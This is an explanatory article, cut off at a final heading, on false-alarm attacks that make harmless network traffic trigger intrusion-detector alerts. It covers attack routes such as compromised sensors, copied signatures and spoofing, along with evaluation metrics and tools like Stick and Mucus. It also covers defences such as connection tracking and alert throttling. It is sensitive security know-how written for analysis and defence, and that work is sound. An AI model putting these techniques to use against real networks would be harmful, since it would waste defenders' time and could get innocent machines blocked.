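# False-alarm attacks on network intrusion detectors: harmless traffic altered to look malicious

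## What a false-alarm attack is

In a false-alarm attack, an attacker deliberately alters or forges harmless network traffic so that an intrusion detector reports it as malicious. An intrusion detector is a system that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when it detects a possible attack. In most organisations, analysts in a security operations centre investigate the alerts, and some alerts also trigger an automatic response, such as blocking the machine that seems to be at fault. The altered or forged traffic does not harm the machine that receives it, but the response does damage by wasting analysts' time or blocking a machine that the business needs.

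Ptacek and Newsham (1998) warned in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that an intruder could force a detector to produce false information, and so distract security staff from the real attack or frame someone else for it. A 2001 paper on detectors that match written patterns used the word "squealing" for provoking false alarms. Research on machine learning, however, has mostly studied how attacks slip past detectors. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, say this is partly because researchers tend to assume that an "adversarial example", an input altered to fool a model, must be an attack packet, when a harmless packet can serve just as well.

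### From the wire to the alert

A temperature and humidity sensor in a factory sends its latest reading to a server in a packet, a short run of bytes. The packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and data bytes, which hold the reading. On each physical link, the packet travels inside a frame, the unit that the local hardware sends and receives. Some networks, such as the one that connects the control units in a car, use frames with no packet inside. A flow is all the packets that two machines exchange in one conversation.

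In the industrial network that Ahsan and Liu describe, a filtering tool first inspects the packet's header and contents. If the packet passes, a router forwards it to the server and saves a copy in a capture file, which goes to the security operations centre. The detector works on that copy, so it cannot observe directly what the packet did when it arrived. Ptacek and Newsham's central criticism was that a passive monitor has to predict how the receiving machine will behave, and cannot even be sure that the machine accepted the packet. A false-alarm attack exploits this limitation by making harmless traffic look malicious.

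The next step is feature extraction, in which software turns raw traffic into the measurements the detector uses. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that the first generation of detectors inspected the contents of packets. Inspecting contents can be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computing power and fails when the contents are encrypted. Many newer detectors instead use summaries of flows, such as a session's length and byte count. This matters to an attacker because rewriting a few data bytes may not affect a detector that only counts them.

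Then comes the decision. A signature-based detector compares the traffic with written patterns of known attacks. One of the patterns that Ptacek and Newsham describe is simply the name of a vulnerable web program, and the detector alerts when that name turns up in a request. There is no score: the pattern matches or it doesn't. A learned detector has a decision rule that machine learning has fitted to example traffic, and it typically produces a score. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the alert threshold stands at 0.8. The sensor's ordinary reading scores 0.05 and passes. The attacker wants a reading that is just as harmless and scores 0.81. (Some learned detectors score "normal" and several types of attack separately and report whichever comes highest, in which case the attacker has to push one of the attack types above "normal".)

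Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic. The security operations centre chooses a compromise, which is called the detector's operating point.

An alert then goes either to an analyst, who looks at the traffic and decides whether the attack was real, or to a program that responds automatically. Automatic responses date back to at least 1998, when Ptacek and Newsham reported that most commercial detectors could take some countermeasure on their own, such as shutting down connections or changing a router's filter list. They also reported that owners could connect the other detectors to custom response programs.

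### Four outcomes, and what "false" means

A false-alarm attack alters harmless traffic so that the detector raises an alert on it. This turns a true negative (no alert on harmless traffic) into a false positive (an alert on harmless traffic). An evasion attack instead alters malicious traffic so that the detector passes it as harmless, which turns a true positive (an alert on a real attack) into a false negative (no alert on a real attack).

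Ahsan and Liu show the difference between evasion and false-alarm attacks on a graph with the share of attacks caught on the vertical axis and the share of harmless traffic flagged on the horizontal axis. Evasion moves the detector's operating point down, and a false-alarm attack moves it to the right. A detector under a false-alarm attack can still catch every real intrusion while its output becomes steadily less useful to the people who read it.

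In Ahsan and Liu's scenario, the attacker already controls the sensor, so an alert about its packets is false even though the sensor is compromised. An analyst who checks only the traffic will close the case, but examining the sensor may reveal the intruder. Provoking alarms from a captured machine therefore draws attention to it. Ahsan and Liu's attacker limits this risk by using several devices and not provoking false alarms from the ones that carry out evasion attacks.

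### Two meanings of "payload"

Writers on network security use "payload" in two senses, and confusing them makes false-alarm attacks sound as if they carry harmful content. The first sense is the data bytes of a packet or frame, excluding the header. Apruzzese and colleagues use this sense when they write that early detectors inspected payloads. The second sense is harmful content, such as an exploit or malware, that does damage at its destination. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, uses this sense when it describes payloads that attackers deliver in lure documents.

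A false-alarm attack may change a message's data bytes, but it doesn't need a harmful payload. In Ahsan and Liu's attack, for example, the attacker crafts the payload of sensor messages without planting malware. The messages still hold relevant sensor readings, and the server handles them as the protocol prescribes.

A false-alarm attacker avoids the constraint that makes evasion hard, which is that a disguised attack must still work. The altered packet only has to remain harmless and be valid enough to reach the detector. The attacker also risks less by failing, because the detector treats the packet as harmless and nobody looks at it, whereas a failed evasion alerts the defenders to a genuine attack.

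Ahsan and Liu also set out two counterarguments to explain why researchers have found evasion the more realistic threat. First, harmless traffic far outnumbers attack traffic in most training data, so the model should be weaker on attacks, where it has seen fewer examples. Second, harmless traffic is varied, so the model should learn to accept a wide range of traffic as normal, and a small change cannot easily push traffic outside that range. Both arguments are plausible, but neither can settle the matter without an experiment.

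### Three routes to a false alarm

The attacker can alter real traffic from a machine they already control. Ahsan and Liu take this approach, assuming that the attacker has compromised at least one device inside the network. The device is authorized to be there and has valid login details, so the filtering tool lets its legitimate packets through. The perturbation, the limited change that the attacker makes to the traffic, only has to move the packet across the detector's decision boundary. However, anyone who controls a machine inside a factory network could also use it for an ordinary attack, which matters when comparing the two kinds of attack.

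A second route is to copy a known attack pattern into a packet that cannot do harm, for instance because the receiving machine does not run the vulnerable program or will discard the packet as malformed. The packet still matches the detector's signature. Ptacek and Newsham showed that a detector may accept packets that the destination rejects. They used this discrepancy to hide attacks, by adding extra characters to the conversation the detector reconstructed, but it also lets a packet set off an alarm without any other machine acting on it. The attacker needs little access, only a way to get a packet onto a link that the detector monitors. If the detector receives everything that enters at the network's border, a sender on the open internet may have enough access. The attacker must also know the pattern, either from a published set of signatures or from probing a copy of the product.

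A slight change to harmless traffic is unlikely to make it match a signature-based detector's precise patterns, as Ahsan and Liu argue. They conclude that such detectors offer few realistic opportunities for false-alarm attacks, but their argument doesn't cover an attacker who copies a pattern outright.

The remaining route is spoofing, which means sending packets with a forged source address so that another machine appears to be the sender. The attacker doesn't need to control the impersonated machine, but does need a network that will forward packets with a false address, and many internet providers filter them out. Replies go to the impersonated machine, so spoofing works better for imitating attacks that need only a single packet than for those that require a two-way exchange first, unless the attacker can also read or predict the replies. An attacker can easily combine spoofing with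 a copied pattern, so that the pattern triggers an alarm and the impersonated machine gets the blame.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker needs knowledge of the detector as well as access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and can calculate which small change will move its score the most. In a black-box attack, the internals are hidden, but under Apruzzese and colleagues' definition the attacker can still submit samples and observe the verdicts. They can then keep modifying a sample until the verdict changes, or train a substitute model on the verdicts and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as some of the features. MITRE describes white-box optimisation as the most effective against its target, and black-box optimisation as generally less effective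 and requiring more queries but much less access.

The term "black-box" is imprecise. Ahsan and Liu use it for an attacker who does not know the model, its features or its training data, and knows only that the detector takes capture files as input. Whether the attacker can also see the detector's verdicts matters a great deal in practice, because the detector is among the best protected parts of a network and its alerts go to the defenders. Apruzzese and colleagues criticise studies that allow the attacker unlimited attempts without anyone noticing. They propose listing the attacker's power over five things separately: the training data, the features, the model, the feedback, and the depth at which the attacker makes changes. Automatic response can provide feedback, which favours false-alarm attacks. If a machine loses its connection moments after sending a certain packet, its operator has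 probably learnt that the detector flagged it.

The most important difference between experiments is whether researchers alter the traffic itself or only the numerical features the detector extracts from it. Altering the features is easier, but the resulting numbers may describe a packet or flow that nobody could send, such as a session with more packets than bytes. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, applied one attack of each kind to both normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled testbed, and urged a critical look at the practice of altering features alone. A false alarm produced by altering only the features reveals a weakness in the model, but does not yet establish that someone on the network could trigger it.

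### What the attacker wants

Corona, Giacinto and Roli (2013), in *Adversarial attacks against intrusion detection systems*, sort attacks on detectors into six groups according to the attacker's goal:

- evasion, which gets an attack past the detector
- overstimulation, which floods the detector with attack patterns to overwhelm the people who read its alerts
- poisoning, which plants misleading examples in the data from which the detector learns
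- denial of service, which disables the detector itself
- response hijacking, which provokes an incorrect alert in order to bring about a particular response
- reverse engineering, which feeds the detector chosen inputs to find out how it works

False-alarm attacks most directly serve overstimulation and response hijacking. Overstimulation requires many alerts. In *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin describe an attacker who hides real malicious activity in a flood of false alerts. They doubt that defenders can stop such floods completely, so they try to make a successful flood require too many resources to be practical. Response hijacking may need only one alert, provided it identifies the right machine and triggers a response. Ptacek and Newsham also recognized this in 1998, when they wrote that attackers could trigger countermeasures against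 legitimate use of the network, often without anyone being able to tell.

In a slower variant of overstimulation, repeated false alarms about one kind of traffic may lead the detector's owners to raise the threshold or switch off the rule that triggers them. A later attack of that kind can then get through undetected.

ATLAS partly covers these attacks under "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data". Adversaries send data that increases the number of detections, and analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the results. The entry dates from 2021 and now also covers AI agents, which an attacker can swamp with trivial events or actions that require a person's approval. It does not mention automatic responses against innocent machines. MITRE grades the technique "Feasible". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), this means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. The two higher grades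 require a demonstration on a realistic system or use by a real attacker. ATLAS covers only AI systems, so the grade does not apply to signature-based detectors or simple blocking rules, which attackers can also trick.

Evidence on false-alarm attacks needs to show whether an attacker with realistic access can make a working detector flag harmless traffic, how often deliberate attempts succeed, and what the response to the alarm does and whom it affects.

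## How false alarms under attack are measured

Researchers test an intrusion detector on traffic they have already labelled harmless or malicious, then count the true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The usual rates divide these counts by different totals, so the same false-alarm attack can look severe by one rate and minor by another.

### Clean and induced rates

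The clean false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless traffic that the detector flags when nobody is manipulating it:

f = FP / (FP + TN)

Its counterpart for malicious traffic is the detection rate, D = TP / (TP + FN).

The induced false-alarm rate, s, is the same fraction as f, but calculated only over deliberately perturbed harmless samples. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) defines it this way for the network inside a car and calls it an attack success rate. The paper uses the same term for the share of malicious frames that go undetected, so readers need to check which rate a figure refers to.

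Some perturbed samples would have set off an alarm anyway, and an attacker deserves no credit for those. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, show the size of the correction in a test on 200 images of handwritten digits. Their attack succeeded on 62.0% of the images if they counted every wrong answer, and on 60.2% if they counted only images that the classifier had got right beforehand. (The two figures imply that it had already got nine wrong.)

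That correction matters most when the attack is weak, because the baseline can then account for the entire result. In one of Hossain and Moriano's scenarios, a decision tree flagged 1,002 of the perturbed harmless frames, or 0.3%. The same model had flagged 1,031 in the clean test, so the 0.3% is not evidence that the attack worked.

To account for the baseline, researchers can either discard the samples that the detector already flagged and compute the rate over the rest, or run the same samples with and without the perturbation and subtract. Subtraction gives the net effect, since a perturbation sometimes cancels a false alarm. But both counts must come from the same samples, and Hossain and Moriano's apparently don't. In another scenario, their neural network missed every malicious frame in both tests, but the clean test had 88 such frames and the attacked test had 6. So the drop from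 1,031 to 1,002 doesn't prove that the perturbation reduced false alarms, either.

Comparing an attack with random noise shows whether the attacker's calculations add false alarms beyond those that any disturbance would cause. Coutinho and colleagues also perturbed intrusion data, and one family of their classifiers flagged 55.2% of harmless samples after a calculated attack and 55.7% after random noise with the same limit on each feature. A second family flagged 51.6% and 50.8%, so calculating the perturbation gave the attacker almost no advantage over random noise. These figures are averages over many configurations of each classifier, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for unaltered data beside them, so it is also unclear how many of the alarms the perturbations caused.

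### The rate over all harmless traffic

An attacker normally perturbs only a fraction of a network's traffic. Suppose the network carries H harmless flows in a day and the attacker perturbs a fraction a of them. The detector flags f(1 − a)H of the untouched flows and saH of the perturbed ones. Adding these and dividing by H gives the false-positive rate over all harmless traffic:

F = (1 − a)f + as

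Here s must count the samples that the detector would have flagged anyway. The attacker's contribution is F − f = a(s − f), which is zero if perturbed traffic sets off alarms as often as ordinary traffic. If a paper reports only the alarm rate u among samples that passed before perturbation, then s = f + (1 − f)u, assuming that samples already flagged stay flagged. The formula for F also covers an attacker who forges M extra flows instead of altering existing ones, with a = M/(H + M) and F measured as a share of all H + M flows.

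Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a special case of this formula, with s = 1. Their intruder exploits a flaw in a signature to send packets that raise an alarm but look harmless to the operator. In their model, a fraction α of harmless events is certain to raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate becomes α + (1 − α)f. It can't fall below α, however good the detector is on ordinary traffic. Only reducing s can bring the rate below α, for instance by rewriting the flawed signature or raising a learned detector's threshold, but either change may make the detector miss real attacks.

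Ahsan and Liu use the opposite simplification, f = 0. If 1% of the devices in a factory network send perturbed messages and the detector flags 80.12% of those messages, F is 0.8012%. They then treat this figure as the share of alerts that are false in a model of analysts' workload, but that is a different quantity. Their scenario has 50,000 devices that each send one message per second, so a false-positive rate of 0.8012% would mean about 400 false alerts a second.

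### The operating point under attack

A detector with an adjustable threshold has a different pair of rates at each setting. Plotting these pairs, with f on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Axelsson (2000) explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that every ROC curve includes the point (0, 0), where the detector never raises an alarm, and the point (1, 1), where it always does. Random guessing produces the diagonal between them, so a useful detector has to lie above it. A signature-based detector generally has a single point instead of a curve.

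Changing the threshold moves the detector's operating point along the curve, but an attack moves it off the curve. If a detector starts at f = 0.001 and D = 0.99, a false-alarm attack that raises the false-positive rate to 0.009 moves the point right to (0.009, 0.99). D stays the same because the attacker hasn't altered any malicious traffic. An evasion attack that hides a third of the intrusions instead moves the point down to (0.001, 0.66).

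Evasion experiments therefore provide no evidence about false alarms. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) explains that the attacker in its test leaves harmless traffic alone, so the counts of false positives and true negatives can't change, and the evaluation mainly reports the detection rate. This is sensible for an evasion study, but it means a detector can pass many such studies without being tested on altered harmless traffic.

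Cárdenas and colleagues modelled both vertical and horizontal movement of the curve two decades before Ahsan and Liu wrote that the literature had reported only vertical movement. They did not, however, measure how far a real attacker could push a detector. They replaced each point (f, D) on the curve, where f is the false-alarm rate and D the detection rate, with (α + (1 − α)f, (1 − β)D). Here α is the fraction of harmless traffic that the attacker can turn into false alarms, and β is the fraction of intrusions that the attacker can hide. They then proposed ranking detectors by their expected cost under the worst attacker within those limits. This can reverse a ranking based on clean tests, since α may differ between detectors. They expected α to be larger for detectors that look for unusual traffic than for those that match signatures. They acknowledge that α and β are difficult to estimate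 in practice.

### Base rates and precision

The ROC curve doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Axelsson argues that this rarity, known as a low base rate, makes the false-positive rate the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. He imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are malicious. Even if the detector catches every malicious record, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

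The quantity that Axelsson calculated is precision, the share of alerts that point to a real attack. If p is the share of all traffic that is malicious, then

precision = Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the harmless term dominates the denominator. The problem has grown with traffic volumes since 2000. Ahmad and Ahmed (2026), in *BARS*, point out that a 1% false-positive rate on 10 million harmless flows a day produces about 100,000 false alerts.

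Now add an attacker. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 harmless and 100 malicious flows in a day, and its detector has D = 0.99 and f = 0.001. Without manipulation, it raises 1,000 false alerts and 99 true ones, so precision is 99/1,099, or 9.0%. The attacker then perturbs 1% of the harmless flows with an induced rate of 0.8:

- The 990,000 untouched flows produce 990 false alerts.
- The 10,000 perturbed flows produce 8,000.
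- The total is 8,990 false alerts, so F is 0.899%.
- Precision falls to 99/9,089, or 1.1%.

The detector still catches 99 of the 100 attacks, but the analysts now have about eight times as many alerts to read. The attacker could have doubled the false alerts by altering only about 1,250 flows, roughly one in 800.

Lowering the detector's false-positive rate on clean traffic, f, barely helps against this attack. If f were a hundred times lower, at 1 in 100,000, precision would be 91% on an ordinary day but 1.2% under the same attack, because the attack would still induce 8,000 alerts. A low false-positive rate on clean traffic is therefore no evidence that a detector resists false-alarm attacks.

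An attacker can also reduce precision by attacking less often, since that lowers p. In the model of Cárdenas and colleagues, an intruder reduces precision most by launching few real intrusions, hiding as many of them as possible, and causing as many false alarms as possible.

### What accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient leave out

Papers often compress the four counts into one score. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts:

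MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for performance no better than chance and −1 for total disagreement.

Here is the same attack on the same detector, scored first with the worked example's traffic and then with a test set that holds equal numbers of harmless and malicious flows:

| Score | Worked example, clean | Worked example, attacked | Equal numbers, clean | Equal numbers, attacked |
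|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.10% | 99.45% | 99.05% |
| Precision | 9.0% | 1.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| F1 | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| MCC | 0.298 | 0.103 | 0.989 | 0.981 |

Accuracy hardly moves in either case. With realistic traffic, the false-alarm attack clearly worsens the other three scores. With equal numbers, it barely changes them, although D, f, a and s are the same in both cases. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of attacks than a working network does, so a precision or MCC measured on one doesn't simply carry over to the other. Reporting D, f and s separately solves this by letting readers apply their own base rate.

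F1 can also mislead when it is averaged across classes. Some papers calculate it for each class of traffic, including the harmless class, and weight each result by the size of its class. In the worked example, F1 for the harmless class falls only from 0.9995 to 0.9955, and harmless flows make up nearly all of the average. The weighted F1 would therefore stay very high when 99 of every 100 alerts were false.

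Hossain and Moriano prefer the Matthews coefficient because it handles imbalanced classes better than accuracy does. In one of their perturbed intrusion tests, Coutinho and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 93.4% but a mean coefficient of only 0.10. In another, mean accuracy rose by almost 18 percentage points under perturbation, while the classifiers labelled 88% of the malicious samples as normal. But the coefficient combines missed attacks with false alarms, so a fall in it could come from either. False positives still need to be reported separately to measure the effect of false-alarm attacks.

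### What counts as one alarm

All of these rates depend on what researchers count as a single item. Axelsson treated ten audit records as one event, which turned 1,000,000 records a day into 100,000 events. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then means one false alarm a day instead of ten. He called this the unit of analysis problem. McHugh (2000) raised the same problem in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, his critique of the detector evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA.

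Counting false alarms per day can make comparisons between detectors unfair. McHugh noted that some detectors in the evaluations he reviewed examined only certain protocols or types of attack. These detectors probably had far fewer chances to raise a false alarm than the others, and a daily total would make them look better for that reason alone.

The choice of unit can completely change the measured result of a deliberate attack. Suppose a captured sensor sends 10,000 altered readings over one long connection. A detector that classifies packets might flag 8,000 of them, an induced rate of 80%. One that classifies whole flows produces a single result for the connection, so its rate is either 0% or 100%. Many security operations centres also use software that merges related alerts. If the 8,000 induced alerts in the worked example came from ten machines, and the software merged alerts of the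 same type from the same machine within each hour, analysts would see at most 240 extra items a day. With the other alerts left separate, this merging would raise precision from 1.1% to at least 7.4%.

Merging alerts does not stop an attacker who needs only one, as in response hijacking. The relevant measure is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ if the attempts are independent. With an induced rate of 1%, 300 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time, so a rate that looks negligible to an analyst may be enough to get a machine blocked. The baseline still matters, because ordinary traffic with f = 0.001 would set off at least one alarm in 26% of batches of the same size.

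Packets from one session are not independent, because they share a sender, a receiver, software and a connection. Some features also depend on earlier packets, such as the sequence number, which depends on how many bytes the sender has already sent. A detector that misjudges one packet will therefore probably misjudge the next. Ahsan and Liu's 83,016 altered messages all came from one client during one run of about eleven and a half hours. Treating them as independent trials would give the lowest success rate, 80.19%, a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points, which is far too small.

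When items in the same group are correlated, statisticians correct for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If 83,000 messages came from 100 sessions of 830 each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 200 independent messages. If all the messages came from one session, researchers could not estimate how much the result would vary between sessions.

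The same caution applies to a clean false-alarm rate of zero. Finding no false alarms among n independent harmless samples rules out only rates above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such samples without one false alarm.

### Checks for a sound test

A high rate of induced false alarms is evidence of a practical attack only if the receiver accepts the altered traffic. The best way to test this is to send the traffic to the receiver. Ahsan and Liu did this with a server, checking for acknowledgements of messages that requested them and monitoring the server's log. They also confirmed that the server rejected messages that broke its access rules, which showed that it did not accept everything it received.

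Researchers who alter only the extracted features have to rely on rules instead. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which tests evasion, allows changes only to what the attacker's own machine controls, such as the size and timing of the packets it sends, and leaves the other machine's replies as they were. After each change, the researchers keep values within the range of the training data, round those that must be whole numbers, and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. These rules would work equally well for harmless traffic, but they don't guarantee that the altered features describe possible traffic. For instance, a flow's total size may not match its packet count multiplied by its average packet size. Coutinho and colleagues enforced fewer constraints, so they called their intrusion results stress tests of the classifier rather than end-to-end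 attacks.

The traffic must also remain harmless, and its being accepted doesn't prove that it has. Hossain and Moriano kept every altered frame within the network's format but explicitly did not claim that the frames kept their meaning. A valid frame may still be dangerous if it reports the wrong speed. If the alteration changes what the receiving machine does, the alarm may not be false. A sound test therefore compares the receiver's behaviour after the original message with its behaviour after the altered one.

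Harmless traffic in the test should also vary as much as it does in ordinary use. Axelsson suspected that the DARPA evaluations changed the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic, which would favour detectors that define normal traffic too narrowly. Such a detector would have a misleadingly low false-positive rate on unaltered traffic but might flag almost anything new, whether or not an attacker had designed it to cause an alarm.

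The most important check is a control using unaltered messages from the same machines, sent over the same network and captured and processed with the same software as the altered ones. Ahsan and Liu's false-alarm rate of 0% on unaltered traffic comes from a public dataset, while their altered messages come from their own testbed. The main text of their paper reports no unaltered messages from that testbed, so some of the alarms could be due to differences between the two networks rather than to the alterations. Sending each reading in both altered and unaltered form, in random order and over many separate sessions, would show whether the alterations cause the alarms.

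## Demonstrations against signature-based detectors

A rule in a signature-based detector lists conditions, and the detector raises an alert when a packet meets all of them. Some conditions apply to the header, which contains the protocol, the addresses, and the port numbers that show which program each end is using. Others apply to the data bytes and usually require a certain string of characters. *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing* (Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2003) gives an example rule that specifies the protocol, the source port, the destination address, the destination port, and a short string within the first 20 data bytes, but allows anything in the rest of the packet.

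None of these conditions tests whether an attack could succeed. A harmless packet with a copied pattern therefore raises the same alert as a real attack, with the same name and priority.

### Squealing

In their 2001 paper *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss introduced the term "squealing", which refers to the pig logo of Snort, a free detector whose rules anyone can read. They tested the idea on Snort version 1.6.3. One of its rules looks for a Trojan, a program that secretly gives an outsider control of a machine. The rule matches any packet in which an inside machine appears to accept a connection on the port that the Trojan uses, without examining the data bytes.

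Patton and colleagues had a program for building custom packets, which they first used to test routers and firewalls. With it they reproduced "almost 100%" of the signatures in 25 rule files, enough to set off several hundred different alarms, one after another or all at once. They never intended to release the program. The paper doesn't report how many packets they sent or how many alerts Snort raised, so "almost 100%" is the share of signatures an attacker could reproduce, not a false-alarm rate.

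They list five uses for squealing:

- Masking noise: a large number of false alarms, with varying sources and patterns, conceals a real attack.
- Misdirection: forged source addresses make one organisation appear to be attacking another.
- Discrediting evidence: if an attacker can plant alarms, nobody can rely on the detector's logs as proof of an attack.
- Conditioning the administrator: the attacker repeats a harmless activity until the administrator dismisses its alarm as a false positive, then uses that activity in a real attack.
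- Poisoning statistics: the attacker feeds misleading traffic to a detector that learns what is normal, especially while it is still learning.

Patton and colleagues showed that they could set off the alarms, but didn't test whether this would lead to misdirection, conditioning or poisoning. Misdirection follows fairly directly from the ability to forge a packet. Conditioning also depends on how administrators behave, and poisoning concerns a type of detector that Patton and colleagues didn't try to attack.

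### Stick, Snot and a measured test

At least three other groups built similar tools at about the same time. The best known was Stick, which converts Snort's rules into a generator of random matching packets. *Fun with Packets*, by Stick's author, Giovanni, describes the tool as an attack on the people who support intrusion detection. Stick set off more than 450 alarms in two seconds, pushed the sensor's processor to 100%, and filled the database with alarms from all kinds of addresses, including impossible ones. Giovanni imagines an analyst searching 60,000 alarms for one real attack, and at that rate Stick would produce them in less than five minutes. These figures come from an informal account that does not describe the test. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise a Stick attack, and thought that quieter, more selective false alarms would be more insidious.

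Mutz and colleagues provide better measurements. They first tried Snot, another tool that reads Snort's rules, and it triggered the correct alert for 528 of 1,212 rules, or 43.6%. Snot was built for a slightly older version of the rule language, so they wrote their own tool, Mucus, for testing detectors. They connected four computers on a private network with very little other traffic and had Mucus send ten packets a second, with random values wherever a rule allowed them. None of the packets could exploit anything.

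Over 100 runs, 949 of Snort's 1,243 rules raised the correct alert every time. Mutz and colleagues report this as a 100% success rate, but they had selected those 949 rules because they worked consistently. The share of all rules, 76.3%, is a fairer figure. Most of the failures occurred because Mucus couldn't translate 188 of the rules. The remaining 106 produced packets that sometimes set off a rule other than the intended one, which would still be a success for an attacker who only wanted to cause false alarms.

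A detector that raises few false alarms in such a test may simply have fewer rules. Mutz and colleagues sent packets based on the same 949 rules to Net Prowler, a commercial detector, and it raised alerts for an average of 10.7%. They then ran seven real attacks and an inert imitation of each. Snort alerted on all fourteen. Net Prowler missed five of the real attacks, so its failure to alert on those five imitations doesn't show that it could distinguish them from real attacks. It detected the real attack and ignored the imitation in only one case. A false-alarm test therefore also needs to report the detection rate on the corresponding real attacks.

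Net Prowler normally scans the network and switches off rules for services that a machine doesn't run. This should prevent some false alarms, but Mutz and colleagues turned all the rules on for their test. The drawback of switching rules off, as Tedesco and Aickelin point out in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, is that the operator may want to know about an attack even if it is aimed at the wrong machine.

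### Why small changes rarely trigger a signature

These results are consistent with Ahsan and Liu's argument that small changes to harmless traffic rarely trigger a signature. Their attacker starts with a genuine sensor message, whereas a squealing attacker starts with the signature and builds a packet around it. That packet doesn't have to resemble the network's ordinary traffic or be useful to the machine that receives it.

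Ahsan and Liu's argument assumes that signatures are precise, and some of Snort's weren't. Mutz and colleagues examined one rule whose string was only two characters long, and it turned up by chance in the random filler of a packet meant to trigger another rule. But that packet already had the right protocol and port numbers, because the two rules were otherwise identical. An ordinary sensor message would have needed its protocol and port numbers changed too.

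Mutz and colleagues also used overlapping rules to disguise a real attack. Snort 1.8.6 stopped at the first rule that matched, so they added the pattern of a minor threat to a working exploit, and Snort reported only the minor threat. This attack carries a harmful payload, but it relies on the same weakness as squealing, since the attacker chooses which alert appears.

### Checking for a connection

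The main defence against squealing is to alert only on packets that belong to an established connection. Most internet traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which two machines establish a connection through a three-way handshake before they exchange data. The first machine asks to connect, the second accepts, and the first confirms. Many early detectors examined each packet in isolation, which Giovanni attributes to vendors' emphasis on speed. Patton and colleagues proposed tracking connections instead, and Snort's developers added a connection tracker called stream4 in version 1.8.

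Mutz and colleagues repeated their main experiment with stream4 switched on (it was off by default). Snort raised no alerts for the forged TCP packets, but it raised the same alerts as before for two protocols that have no handshake: the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which carries short exchanges such as domain-name lookups, and the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), which carries error reports and test messages. By their counts, stream4 stopped 739 of the 949 working imitations from triggering alerts, leaving 210, or 22%, that still did.

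Tracking connections is especially useful against spoofing, because an attacker who can't see the replies normally can't complete the TCP handshake. This makes it harder to frame another machine for an attack, which matters when a detector automatically blocks the apparent sender. Patton and colleagues also suggested checking a packet's direction with sensors on both sides of the firewall, since a reply from an inside machine should reach the inside sensor first and a forgery sent from outside would not.

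Connection tracking doesn't stop an attacker who opens a real connection. Suppose the attacker connects to a public web server and requests a vulnerable program that the server doesn't have. The server returns an error, but the request has already matched the rule. Tedesco and Aickelin argue that tracking makes the attack harder, because the attacker must send at least three packets instead of one and find a machine on the monitored network that will respond. Public web servers respond to almost anyone, though, so this adds little work for an attacker who doesn't need to hide the source. Some rules also can't rely on tracking because the exploit they describe fits in a single packet.

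Liesen (2002), in *Snot attacks and -z est option*, a message to Snort's mailing list, described several weeks of tests with Snot. Most of the alerts remained when Liesen tried the defence of setting Snort to consider only established connections. An overnight run also made Snort create so many files that it reached the system's limit and shut down.

Green (2002), a Snort developer who replied on the list, asked whether stream4 was running and whether the remaining alerts came from UDP and ICMP. In Mutz and colleagues' test of Snot, those two protocols accounted for only 165 of the 528 correct alerts (31%). They may not fully explain why most of Liesen's alerts remained, but stream4 being inactive could. Green suspected that a commonly misconfigured logging mode had caused the shutdown.

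Green also noted that an attacker could have many hijacked machines ask name servers for their software version. Snort would raise just as many alerts, and each would correctly report a real query. An analyst who took the alert as a sign that a break-in was being prepared would be mistaken, and checking the connection can't correct that mistake.

A detector that can't prevent false alarms can limit how many alerts it records. Tedesco and Aickelin tested this on recorded traffic containing a flood of packet fragments. A filter that allowed one alert a second for this type of attack, plus short bursts, cut the total from 300,299 alerts to 109. But the filter discards alerts above the limit without checking whether they are real, so it could lose the alerts from a genuine attack of the same type. Tedesco and Aickelin suggest compressing repeated alerts instead, which preserves more of the evidence.

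### Current Snort and Suricata

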